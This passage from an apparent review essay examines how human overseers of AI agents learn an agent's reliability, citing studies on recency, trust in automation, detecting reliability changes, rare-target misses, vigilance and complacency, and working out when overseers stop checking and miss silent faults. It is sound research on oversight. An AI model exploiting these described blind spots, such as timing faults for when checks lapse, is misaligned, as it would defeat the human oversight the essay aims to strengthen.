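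The delta rule needs no memory of individual cases, and it makes old outcomes fade much faster than instance-based learning does. With a learning rate of 0.30, an outcome ten trials older than the latest one counts less than 3% as much, compared with 30% in the instance-based model with the usual decay of 0.5. When no outcomes come in, an estimate under the delta rule doesn't change, while one under instance-based learning drifts as the stored cases age. Both models closely tracked the choices in Konstantinidis's experiment, so the results don't show which is more accurate.

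The delta rule's simplicity makes it easy to work out when recency is an error. Suppose an agent's failure rate suddenly changes and the overseer sees every outcome. On average, each outcome closes a fraction φ of the gap between the estimate and the new rate, so after n outcomes a share (1 − φ)ⁿ of the gap is left. If the failure rate p stays constant instead, the estimate never settles. It wobbles around p with a standard deviation of

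√[ φ/(2 − φ) × p(1 − p) ]

The table applies both formulas to three of the fitted medians, including the highest and the lowest.

| Learning rate φ | Outcomes needed to absorb half of a change | Wobble around a steady 5% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 34 | about 2 points |
| 0.06 | about 11 | about 4 points |
| 0.30 | about 2 | about 9 points |

Variation of 9 points around a rate of 5% is lopsided, because the estimate can't go below zero. Most of the time, a fast learner believes that the agent almost never fails, but for a short while after each failure, they believe it fails about a third of the time.

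With the earlier payoffs (+1 for accepting a sound action, −5 for accepting a faulty one and 0 for checking), accepting is worthwhile when the failure rate is below one in six. If the agent fails a steady 5% of the time, the overseer should therefore accept every action. But a single failure raises a fast learner's estimate (φ = 0.30) from 5% to 34%, and they check the next two actions unnecessarily. A slow learner's estimate (φ = 0.02) rises only from 5% to 7%, so they keep accepting.

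Now suppose an update makes the agent fail half the time. The fast learner starts checking after the first failure. The slow learner accepts about 15 more actions, seven or eight of them faulty. With these payoffs, the slow learner loses about 26 points more than the fast learner in each breakdown, but the fast learner loses about 0.07 points per action to needless checks. Fast learning is therefore better only if the agent breaks down this badly more often than roughly once in 400 actions. Whether a strong recency effect helps or hurts an overseer may thus depend on how often the agent breaks down, which the overseer has probably never estimated.

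People may not have a single learning rate. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, collected over 600,000 choices from 862 people, who each chose repeatedly among four options whose rewards drifted up and down. The researchers fitted models to most of the participants and tested how well each model predicted the choices of the others, which guessing would get right 25% of the time.

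The best version of the delta rule predicted 60.6% of the choices. Replacing its formula with a neural network that could learn any other formula raised accuracy only to 60.8%. Letting the update for one option depend on the person's estimates for the others raised it to 65.4%, and adding a flexible memory of past rewards and actions raised it to 68.3%, which matched the accuracy of a neural network with almost no built-in assumptions. Some parts of this memory followed only the last few rewards, while others reflected the whole session.

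An overseer with such a memory could react sharply to this morning's failure and still hold a stable view of the agent's record over the year. Eckstein and colleagues also found that people were more likely to stay with an option whose reward had just risen than with one whose reward had just fallen. The delta rule predicts the opposite, because when the latest reward is the same, a lower one before it reduces the average. The blended value in instance-based learning is also a weighted average, so the basic model should make the same wrong prediction. An overseer who responds to trends might trust an agent that has gone from bad to mediocre more than one that has gone from excellent to mediocre.

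### First impressions and old records

In some earlier experiments, people were slow to adapt even when they could see everything. In *Doomed to repeat the successes of the past*, Rakow and Miler (2009) gave people choices between two risky options and changed the odds of one along the way. Participants settled quickly into each new problem but were slow to respond once the payoffs changed. Konstantinidis and colleagues call this stickiness. Gonzalez reports that an instance-based model accurately predicted people's choices in four of these problems, so ordinary memory may be enough to produce stickiness.

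Rakow and Miler also gave some participants a summary of past outcomes. The summary improved their early choices but either had no effect on later ones or made them worse, even though participants sensibly gave it less weight over time. Many tools for managing AI agents could show a similar summary, such as "98% of tasks completed successfully since January". That figure would help someone new to the agent, but after an update it would mostly describe a model that was no longer running.

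First impressions can also come from luck. In *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience*, Kóbor, Kardos and colleagues (2021) used a game in which people pump up a balloon on a screen. Each pump earns more points, but if the balloon bursts, its points are lost. In one experiment, 80 young adults played with 30 balloons. The researchers made the first five or ten unusually tough or fragile and did not tell the participants when this stopped.

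After a lucky start, people became more cautious once the odds returned to normal, and after an unlucky start they became bolder. But the start still had some effect on how they played, and whether it had lasted five balloons or ten made no reliable difference. In a second experiment, 90 people played a separate opening phase before 30 ordinary balloons. On the ordinary balloons that did not burst, those who had been unlucky averaged 7.1 pumps, compared with 7.9 after a neutral start and 8.1 after a lucky one. They took more risks as the game went on.

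The differences in the second experiment are small compared with the variation between individuals, and Kóbor and colleagues describe their analyses as exploratory. They also cite a study that rigged only the first three balloons, in which players with lucky starts still behaved differently from those with unlucky starts in every later phase. These results suggest that the effect of a bad first day with an agent weakens with experience but may outlast the problem that caused it. The balloon players kept getting new evidence because they had to keep pumping to earn anything, whereas an overseer who can stop using the agent after a bad first day may get no new evidence about it.

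### Groups against individuals

A company might hope to correct one reviewer's errors by having several people decide together. Lejarraga, Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2014), in *Decisions from Experience*, compared 20 people working alone with 20 groups of three, in which the members shared one computer. Each individual or group played six games of 100 choices with full feedback, and in each game the better option became the worse one partway through. The instructions warned that the odds might change.

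Groups chose the better option 77% of the time before the switch but only 45% of the time after it. Individuals did so 69% of the time before and 53% after. Whether the odds changed suddenly or gradually made almost no difference, which is surprising because a sudden change seems easier to spot.

Lejarraga and colleagues favour an explanation based on memory. Three people together remember more past outcomes than one person does, which helps until those outcomes become misleading. Compared with individuals, groups chose more like someone who gives equal weight to every outcome seen so far, and an instance-based model fitted their choices best with a lower decay parameter, meaning slower forgetting. The researchers also considered whether groups fall into routines to avoid arguing over every choice. They simulated trios that followed a majority vote and trios that changed course only when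 all three members agreed. In five of the six games, both kinds adapted earlier and further than the real groups, so these voting rules alone don't explain the result.

The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that groups were more attached than individuals to the initially better option throughout. The share of choices going to that option fell from 77% to 55% for groups and from 69% to 47% for individuals, a drop of 22 percentage points in both cases. Groups also switched between options less often. Lejarraga and colleagues take the equal drops as evidence that commitment was not the main cause, but a constant difference in commitment would also produce equal drops.

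On either reading, a panel that does better than a single reviewer while an agent is stable may do worse after an update. However, the members of each experimental group had all seen the same outcomes. Panel members who use an agent for different kinds of work would have different experiences with it, and one of them might encounter a fault introduced by the update early.

### After a rare event

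In the models described so far, the influence of a single outcome fades steadily as new ones arrive. Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015), in *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, report a different pattern after rare events. A follow-up, *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect*, traces this pattern trial by trial across a large set of experiments. After a risky choice brings a rare success, people are relatively likely to take the risk again on the next trial, but least likely to on the trial after that. Their willingness then rises for about 15 trials before it falls again.

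Plonsky and his co-authors explain the dip and the climb by proposing that people look for patterns in the sequence of outcomes. Simple decay cannot produce either effect. Suppose an overseer has seen a long run of sound actions, one failure and then a few more sound actions. Right after the failure, they may relax because they recall that failures rarely come in pairs. Later, the recent run of sound actions looks like the run that came before the failure, and they start to expect another failure. On this account, similar sequences bring the failure back to mind, however old it is.

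Rare bad outcomes also produced a wave when people had full feedback, but not when they had partial feedback. An overseer who checks everything might therefore be more wary a dozen actions after a failure than two actions after it. Someone who measured the overseer's caution only on the next action or two would misjudge the failure's effect.

Other researchers doubt how general the effect is. In *Choice rates are independent from perceived patterns (when patterns are not obvious)*, Yechiam, Ashby and Konstantinidis (2020) answer a critique by Plonsky and Teodorescu and say that their own data contain no significant wave. They did find ordinary recency, but it was only weakly related to how often people chose each option overall. They also argue that an experiment by their critics changed both the patterns and how often good and bad outcomes occurred, so it could not isolate the effect of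 patterns.

That reply defends a view about preferences and does not rely on instance-based learning. Nobody seems to have published a reply from the instance-based side, but one could start from the simple model of repeated choice, which stores only the option and its outcome. If a modeller added the last few outcomes to the stored situation, the theory's rule for matching similar cases would make an old failure more active whenever recent outcomes resembled those that preceded it. This would be one more feature chosen after seeing the data, so it would need a test on new data.

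### From buttons to agents

Pressing a button for points differs from supervising an agent. Konstantinidis's participants earned an average bonus of 26 cents, and the risky option's odds changed at a constant rate from one extreme to the other. The researchers point out that many real changes go in cycles, which makes old experience useful. For example, if an accounting agent performs poorly at the end of every quarter, an overseer who remembers only the past month will fail to anticipate the problem each time.

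A more serious difference is that people in the experiments always see the outcome when they choose the risky option, while people who accept an agent's action without checking it often don't. The table compares the arrangements.

| Situation | After taking the risk (accepting) | After playing safe (checking) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment with partial feedback | Risky outcome seen | Risky outcome not seen |
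| Experiment with full feedback | Risky outcome seen | Risky outcome seen |
| Oversight, faults show at once | Fault seen | Fault seen |
| Oversight, faults stay silent | Fault not seen | Fault seen |

The experiments are a reasonable guide when faults are visible immediately, for example when code crashes as soon as it runs. Partial feedback also resembles what an overseer sees after rejecting an agent's work without reading it and doing the job by hand. But none of the experiments described here matches the last row, which covers a wrong figure in a report or a payment to the wrong supplier.

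The result for worsening options is no longer reassuring when an overseer accepts everything unchecked. Participants with partial feedback dropped the worsening button 67% of the time because they kept pressing it and seeing it fail. An overseer who doesn't check won't see the failures. If the agent improves instead, an overseer who is still checking will see the improvement, so the closest figure is the 52% with full feedback, which is still low.

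Strong recency may also become a disadvantage when the overseer sees the outcomes only of actions they check. Suppose again that an agent fails half the time after an update, with the same payoffs, but that the overseer is now checking every action and estimates the failure rate at 50%. Under the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.30, four sound actions in a row bring the estimate below one in six, and the overseer stops checking. Such a run will occur after about 30 actions on average. From then on the overseer sees no outcomes, so the estimate stays at about 12% while half of the agent's actions are faulty. With a learning rate of 0.02, the overseer would need to see about 55 sound actions in a row before stopping, which will practically never happen.

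Real people are less rigid than this, and most would look again out of curiosity or unease. Even a few random checks would make a large difference. If the fast learner checked one action in 20 regardless of their current estimate, they would find a fault after about 40 actions on average, and that one fault would make them resume checking every action.

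## Experiments with automation whose reliability changes

Automation researchers have run experiments similar to the button tasks, except that people do a job with advice from an automated aid whose reliability changes during the experiment. These aids are much simpler than AI agents because they give one answer at a time and never act on their own.

### Learning how reliable an aid is

The most detailed evidence comes from a task in which students classified ships on a map. For each ship, a student chose one of six types, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and accepted or rejected it. The computer then showed the correct answer, and the student moved a slider to estimate the probability that the aid would classify the next ship correctly. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses three such experiments, with 240 students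 in all. Two of them come from *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022).

| Experiment | Reliability of the aid |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% or 60% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 |
| 2 | Steady 75%, or switching between 95% and 55% every 40 ships |
| 3 | 90% for 40 ships, then 70%, 50% or 30% for 40, then 90% for 80 |

Nobody told the students in advance that the aid's reliability would change. On average, their estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The latest outcome strongly affected each estimate. Hutchinson and colleagues found that students who had been through a period of low reliability gave lower estimates even after the aid had recovered.

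Strickland and his co-authors fitted eight models to each student's estimates. One gave equal weight to every outcome, which would be right if reliability never changed. Two used the delta rule, which corrects a running estimate after each outcome. Three assumed that students recalled particular past outcomes. Another assumed that students kept an estimate until the evidence showed it to be "broken", and the last assumed that they learned nothing. After a penalty for extra parameters, the delta rule with two learning rates did best in seven of the eight conditions. In the eighth, another model did better because of one unusual student.

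In this model, a student keeps a slow estimate and a fast one. They report the slow estimate unless the gap between the two is large enough to suggest that something has changed, in which case they report the fast one. Across conditions, the average slow learning rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 and the average fast rate from 0.11 to 0.44. For example, a student might have rates of 0.03 and 0.35 and switch when the gap exceeds 30 percentage points. If both estimates start at 90%, the student reports 87% after one failure, 38% after a second failure in a row, and 85% after a success that follows. An overseer like this would seem alarmed after two bad actions and reassured after the next good one, even though their slow estimate had barely changed.

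The slow estimate also explains the lag. In the group whose aid fell from 90% to 30%, the average slow rate was 0.04. At this rate, a student's slow estimate would fall from 90% to 42% over the 40 ships at 30%, then rise to 81% after another 40 ships at 90%. In three of the conditions the average rate was 0.01, at which 40 outcomes move the estimate only a third of the way to the aid's current reliability.

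A single delta rule could not reproduce both patterns. It understated the effect of the latest outcome, and a learning rate high enough to match that effect made the fit to longer trends worse. This agrees with evidence from Eckstein's reward task that people's memory tracks both the last few outcomes and the whole session. Strickland and colleagues did not test instance-based learning. It might fit these estimates with a single decay parameter, because its forgetting curve gives the latest case extra weight and many older cases a little.

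One of the memory models bears on the dispute about the wavy recency effect. Like Plonsky's account of the wave, it assumes that people look for earlier stretches that resemble the last few outcomes and expect whatever came next. The model fitted very badly. Students thought better of the aid right after a success, but each block had a fixed number of successes, so a success made the next answer slightly less likely to be correct. A student who tracked such patterns would have thought worse of the aid after a success. This counts against pattern-seeking in stated estimates, although the wave itself appeared in choices.

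Students differed widely, which the averages don't show. One model fit clearly better than the others for 83% of students, but the best model varied from student to student. Depending on the condition, one of the two delta rules fit best for 26% to 61% of these students, the "broken estimate" model for 9% to 37%, and the model with no learning for up to 47%. The no-learning model's share was highest where reliability dipped only from 90% to 70%. Some of the students it fit best may have lost interest in the slider, but a dip of that size is also easy to miss.

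### Trust ratings and reliance

People's use of an automated aid depends only partly on how reliable they think it is. Hutchinson and colleagues found that students accepted an aid's advice more when they thought it was more reliable than their own judgement, but that a period of low reliability made their acceptance of the advice diverge from their estimates of the aid's reliability.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found a wider gap. They analysed data from 80 online workers. Each worker viewed 300 images of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49 and said which colour was more common. An aid then gave its own answer, and the worker could switch. For half of the workers, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100%, in steps of ten points every 50 images. For the other half, it fell from 100% to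 50%. The workers never learned which answers were correct. Every ten images, they rated how strongly they agreed that they could trust the aid.

Trust ratings stayed flat and did not differ between the groups. Reliance, measured as how often people switched when the aid disagreed with them, rose by about 2 points per step as the aid improved and fell by about 3 points per step as it got worse. The difference between these trends was statistically significant, although neither trend was significant on its own.

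These workers may have sensed the aid's reliability without changing their stated opinion of it. But in this task, people can rely more on a more reliable aid even if they learn nothing about it. Suppose someone gets 70% of first answers right. When the aid disagrees, they switch 60% of the time if their answer was wrong and 40% of the time if it was right, because people tend to feel less sure of wrong answers. A perfect aid disagrees only when the person is wrong, so they switch 60% of the time. With an aid that is right half the time, the person is wrong in only 30% of disagreements, so they switch 46% of the time. Measured reliance differs by 14 points, about as much as Holland and colleagues observed, even though the person's habits are the same in both cases. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare switching rates separately for right and wrong first answers.

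An earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues used the same changes in reliability, but trust fell in both groups, even the one whose aid was improving. Accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability. When another group's aid started at 70% reliability instead of 50%, trust rose as the aid improved. An aid that starts no better than chance may therefore make a bad impression that later improvement doesn't undo. Rittenberg's participants also saw the recommendation before the image, whereas Holland's first gave an answer of their own. Holland and colleagues suggest that answering first may change how people see the advice.

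The flat ratings might also have been due to a lack of feedback, so Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, showed 80 participants the true answer after every image. Trust still did not follow reliability. People who started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout than the other group trusted theirs, even at the end, when the first group's aid was right only half the time and the other group's was perfect. This would be a strong primacy effect, but the statistical test has 452 degrees of freedom from 80 people. It therefore seems to treat each person's repeated ratings as independent, which would overstate the certainty of the difference.

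The students in the ship task also had feedback on every decision, and their estimates did change, perhaps partly because of how the question was worded. Asking for the probability that the next answer will be correct directs people to the aid's record, while asking whether they can trust the system invites a general opinion. A manager who wants to know what overseers have learned about an agent should probably ask how many of its next 100 actions they expect to be faulty.

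### Whether early or late failures do more harm

Researchers have reported conflicting results on whether early or late failures damage trust more. Early failures should do more damage if first impressions last, and late ones should if recent events dominate. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) cites one robot study in which failures at the end of a task reduced trust most, and another, by Rossi and colleagues, in which severe errors at the beginning did. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* describes a project on AI errors that found early errors more damaging.

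Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, trace part of the disagreement to how researchers measured trust. One study they discuss used a questionnaire after the session and found that late failures reduced trust more. Another added up ratings from the whole session and found that early failures did. Both results could arise even if timing made no difference to how people reacted. Suppose a person rates trust eight times on a seven-point scale, starting at 6, dropping to 4 after a failure, and regaining half a point with each further rating until they are back at 6. An early failure would lower the total more because more of the reduced ratings would fall within the session, while a late failure could leave trust lower at the end because the person would have less time to recover.

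| Measure | Failure after the second rating | Failure after the sixth rating |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate drop | 2 points | 2 points |
| Average of all eight ratings | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Final rating | 6 | 4.5 |

The average includes the whole recovery from the early failure but only the start of the recovery from the late one, so it makes the early failure look worse. The late failure looks worse in the final rating because people give that rating just after it. According to *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, most research takes a single "snapshot" of trust, typically after the task or at the end of the experiment. A late snapshot is still useful for understanding decisions people make at that moment. For example, a manager who decides on Friday whether to extend an agent's permissions will rely on their trust that day, even if it would have changed by Tuesday.

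Ebinger and colleagues put 40 people in a driving simulator with automation that let them watch videos on a tablet. On the third of three 15-minute drives, the car swerved hard into the next lane twice, either early or late in the drive. Drivers rated their trust aloud eight times per drive, which let the researchers compare ratings just before and after a failure. Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that was not significant.

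With 20 drivers in each group and large differences between drivers, this result does not rule out a real effect of up to about 20 points. The drivers had also completed two drives before the early failure, so it was not their first impression of the system, although the researchers told them that each drive used a different version. The study is better evidence about recovery after a failure. Among drivers with early failures, trust fell at once and took several ratings to return, but they monitored the road more during failures and less afterward. A few minutes after a failure, a driver could still report reduced trust while watching the video as much as before.

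Trust depends on how severe an error is as well as when it occurs. Freel, Pias and colleagues asked 364 people to work with an AI image classifier as either military operators or social media moderators. Each person saw 14 images. For most, the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. The rest saw no error. Participants rated their trust once, at the end, on a five-point scale. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, after a severe error on the last image, compared with 3.35 after a minor error in the same place. Differences between individual conditions were significant only in the military role.

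The only rating came at the end, so people who saw the error last had no chance to recover. The significant differences that Freel and colleagues list also don't separate timing from severity, because they compare a severe last error with minor errors and with no error, but not with a severe first error. *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) examines how the timing of errors affects people's willingness to follow AI advice. Willingness to follow advice is closer to what overseers do than a trust rating is, since people may resume relying on a system before their trust ratings recover, as the driving study shows.

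### Learning to correct an AI's stated confidence

Many AI systems give a confidence figure with their answers, and it is often too high. An overseer who knows this can discount it. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people learn from experience how much to discount it. On each of 50 trials, 200 participants saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, then the AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The dots were evenly split between the colours, so participants could do well only by learning how the AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy.

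The AI was right half the time in every condition. With standard confidence, it was probably right when its confidence was above 50%. The overconfident AI was probably right only when its confidence was above 75%, and the underconfident AI was probably right when its confidence was above 25%. In the reverse condition, the AI was probably wrong when its confidence was high.

| Condition | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
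|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reverse | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for too much or too little confidence within 50 trials and ended up as accurate as the standard group. Li and Steyvers describe how they did it with a simple formula:

log-odds that the AI is right, as the person sees it = b + w × log-odds of its stated confidence

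Here b is baseline trust and w is how strongly the person responds to the stated figure. Participants adjusted both after each outcome. At first they treated a stated 50% as about 65%. By the end, judging by the fitted values of b, the group with the overconfident AI treated it as about 13%, and the group with the underconfident AI treated it as about 92%.

The reverse condition was much harder. In the last 20 trials, 44% of its participants got 60% or less right, compared with under 15% in the other groups. Those who learned ended with a negative w, meaning that they treated high confidence as a warning. The others ended with a w of about zero, meaning that they had stopped believing the figure but had not learned to use it in reverse. In the fitted model, the learners changed w about 30 times as fast as the others after the AI's errors, and about three times as fast after its correct answers.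 All participants began by assuming that confidence goes with accuracy, and many did not collect enough contrary evidence, or pay enough attention to it, to reverse that assumption.

This is encouraging for ordinary overconfidence, but Li and Steyvers made the AI's confidence an unusually informative signal. An ideal observer who saw only that confidence could have correctly judged 97% of the AI's answers as right or wrong. The confidence figures also kept the same meaning for all 50 trials, so the experiment shows how people correct a wrong assumption but not how they notice a change. An overseer who has learned to discount one model's confidence could keep doing so with its successor, whose confidence may not need discounting.

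### Detecting a change

Most of these experiments did not ask participants to say when they thought the aid had changed, but *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024) did. Twenty students watched a robot arm in virtual reality sort objects into two bins with an accuracy of 25%, 50% or 75%. They pressed a button when they felt they understood the robot's accuracy, after which the accuracy might change. They then either pressed again when they noticed a change and once more when they felt sure of the new level, or reported that nothing had changed. The students made these judgements before they had seen enough to justify much confidence.

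Suppose a student knows that the robot has been right half the time. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 75%, with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, the student needs to see about 23 objects after the change. At four seconds per object, that takes about a minute and a half. But each student completed 37 rounds in about an hour, which left time for at most 24 objects per round to judge both the robot's old and new reliability.

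Changes in a good agent are far harder to detect. If an agent's failure rate doubles from 2% to 4%, an overseer who wants the same odds must see the outcomes of more than 400 actions, even if they remember everything and know the old rate exactly. So a slow response to a change of this size is not a bias. Systematic error is clearer in the experiments where evidence was plentiful. For example, students' estimates of an aid's reliability still lagged dozens of outcomes after it had fallen from 90% to 30%.

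The experiments also supply outcomes much faster than most agents do. A student in the ship task with a slow learning rate of 0.03 needed about 23 ships to adjust halfway to a change in the aid's reliability. An overseer who learned at that rate from an agent that finishes eight jobs a day would need about three days. An agent might also become unreliable halfway through a job as its context builds up, which cannot happen to an aid that gives single answers. Finally, the students had no other work to do, and Strickland and colleagues suggest that busy operators may stop updating their estimates and fall back on old ones.

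Outcomes are also often less clear in real work than in experiments. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five difficult reasoning questions with a language model. Before the last question, the model had always argued for the correct answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the consistently right model persuaded them 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the consistently wrong model was at least as persuasive as the consistently right one.

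Jones and colleagues also found that reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. Five conversations are too few to show whether people would eventually have noticed the errors by themselves. But students in a preliminary test got only 47% of the two-choice questions right, so the questions were hard enough that participants could rarely check the model's arguments against their own knowledge. An auditor reading unfamiliar code has the same difficulty.

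Most of these experiments also treat all failures as alike. In the ship task, the aid's errors did not depend on the type of ship, so a single percentage fully described its reliability. Real agents tend to fail at particular jobs, and which jobs they fail at can change. After an update, an agent might still fail 5% of the time but make errors in payments instead of typos. An overseer who tracked only the overall failure rate, even perfectly, would miss this change.

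## Experiments on rare failures and long watches

The aids in those experiments were wrong often, so people had plenty of errors to learn from, but a working agent may complete hundreds of actions between faults. Psychologists have studied the effect of such rarity mainly through visual search, in which a person looks at a display and says whether it contains a target.

### Missing rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search simulated baggage images. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase the low-prevalence effect.

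In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, Miyazaki (2015) analysed data from 97 students who did a similar task. Each image showed six objects on a noisy background, and the students looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. They knew how common tools would be, and they learned after each answer whether they were right.

| Images with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
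|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 2.7% | 3.63 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 19.0% | 0.4% | 3.40 | 0.76 |
| 2% | 33.4% | 0.1% | 3.45 | 1.24 |

The students could still tell the two kinds of image apart about as well, but they demanded much more evidence before reporting a tool. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. Rarity raised the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because the less precise studies reported larger shifts and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

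These misses could occur because people become stricter about what they accept as a target or because they stop searching too soon. For example, an auditor might read the line in which an agent deleted a backup and decide that it looks fine, or might close the log before reaching that line. The criterion in the table can't distinguish between these two causes, because a search that ends early also produces fewer hits and slightly fewer false alarms.

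Eye tracking can show whether people missed a target because they never looked at it or because they looked at it and failed to recognize it. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 32 students looked for a T or an O among 24 symbols, and each target appeared on 10% of trials. Under ordinary conditions, students missed 32% of the targets. They never looked at the target on 18% of the trials that had one, and on another 14% they looked straight at it but answered that there was none. Earlier studies reviewed in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) found that rarity makes both kinds of miss more common.

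Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, gave 141 students a similar task with a target on 10% of trials. Students who took longer to decide that a display had no target tended to score much better, with a correlation of 0.79.

People who don't hear about their misses need another way to decide when to stop searching. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, found that the time people took to find targets affected how long they searched when no target was present. An auditor who has mostly found obvious faults near the top of a log might therefore learn to stop reading early.

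### When rarity widens the definition of a fault

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people dots in shades from purple to blue, one at a time, and asked whether each dot was blue. As the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6%, people began to call purple dots blue. They did this even when the researchers warned them about the effect or paid them to resist it.

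Another of these experiments was closer to oversight. According to Big Think, participants imagined sitting on a board that reviews the ethics of research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants began to object to harmless ones. Levari and his co-authors call this widening of what counts as unethical prevalence-induced concept change. It lowers the criterion, whereas the low-prevalence effect raises it.

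Whether people learn the right answer after each judgement explains much of the difference. In a large online study of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next*, rarity made people stricter when they received feedback. Without feedback, this effect disappeared, and people shifted slightly the other way, though the shift was statistically unreliable. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports a similar pattern in both experts and novices, who became stricter with feedback but did not shift significantly without it.

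The explanation Caruso and colleagues offer is that when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which strengthens the habit of answering "no". Without feedback, they suggest, a person who keeps answering "no" may start to doubt their own idea of what a target looks like.

Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback and still found more misses when targets were rare, so feedback isn't the only influence. The kind of task also seems to matter. Levari's participants judged one item at a time from a continuous range, while those in Dewis's experiment searched for a well-defined shape among many others. The table gives a rough summary.

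| Task | Right answer shown each time | No right answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judging single, ambiguous items | Stricter criterion | Little change, or a wider definition |
| Searching for a target among many items | Much stricter criterion | Often stricter, but less so |

An approval prompt resembles the case in the first row. If an agent improves and its overseer rarely learns how borderline actions turned out, the overseer may begin to reject actions they would once have approved. Auditing a long log resembles the case in the second row, so the overseer is more likely to miss more failures. Caruso and colleagues warn that the low-prevalence effect may be larger in laboratory studies with constant feedback than in workplaces where people seldom learn whether they were right.

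### Long watches and competing tasks

The low-prevalence effect is a difference in detection between people who face common targets and people who face rare ones. Vigilance decrement is a fall in detection during a watch, even when the rate of targets stays the same. In the classic demonstration, Norman Mackworth's clock test (1948), people watched a pointer that moved one step each second and reported the few times it jumped two steps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three half-hours.

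A short watch may show no such decline. Peltier and Becker gave their students a 15-minute task with 410 letters, in which they had to press a button whenever an X followed an A. Students did about 2 percentage points better in the last quarter than in the first. Students who best maintained their performance over the 15 minutes also tended to find more of the rare targets in the search task, but the correlation was only 0.29.

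The displays also differ. Mackworth's jumps were over in a moment, whereas *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the person moves on. Watching an agent click through a website is more like Mackworth's task, while an auditor can reread a log.

Inattention may still contribute to the low-prevalence effect. Dewis and colleagues had 60 people each search 1,420 displays and asked them, after a quarter of the searches, whether they had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most of the statistical comparisons, mind wandering alone explained the misses about as well as mind wandering and target rarity together. The researchers conclude that mind wandering accounts for much of the effect, but probably not all.

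Part of this link may run in the other direction, because finding a target may make people more likely to say that they were concentrating. If rare targets make people bored, their minds should wander more on all displays, since they can't know in advance which ones contain a target. But Dewis and colleagues found a reliable difference in wandering only on displays with a target. Mind wandering also can't explain why people stop searching too soon when targets are rare, because it made them slower to decide that there was no target, while rarity made them faster.

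Complacency, or checking too little, usually arises when people have other tasks to do. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people steered and managed fuel in a flight simulation while automation monitored the engine gauges. They caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low.

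*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reports that the automation's reliability did not affect complacency when people had only the automated task to watch. In eye-tracking studies it reviews, people who missed failures had looked less at the automated gauges. Moving the gauges to the centre of the screen did not help, which suggests that people were attending to the manual tasks rather than simply overlooking the display.

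An overseer who misses a fault ten minutes into an audit because faults are rare shows the low-prevalence effect. If the overseer catches faults in the first hour but misses them in the third, that is vigilance decrement. Complacency is the more likely explanation if the overseer was answering email and hardly looked at the log.

### Training people on phishing emails

Phishing emails resemble what an overseer reviews more closely than letters and dots do. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) tested whether the share of phishing emails in training affects how people judge later emails. Participants first judged 10 emails, 2 of them phishing. They then judged 40 more, of which 10, 20 or 30 were phishing depending on the group, and learned after each whether they were right. Finally, they judged another 10 emails, again with 2 phishing emails and no feedback.

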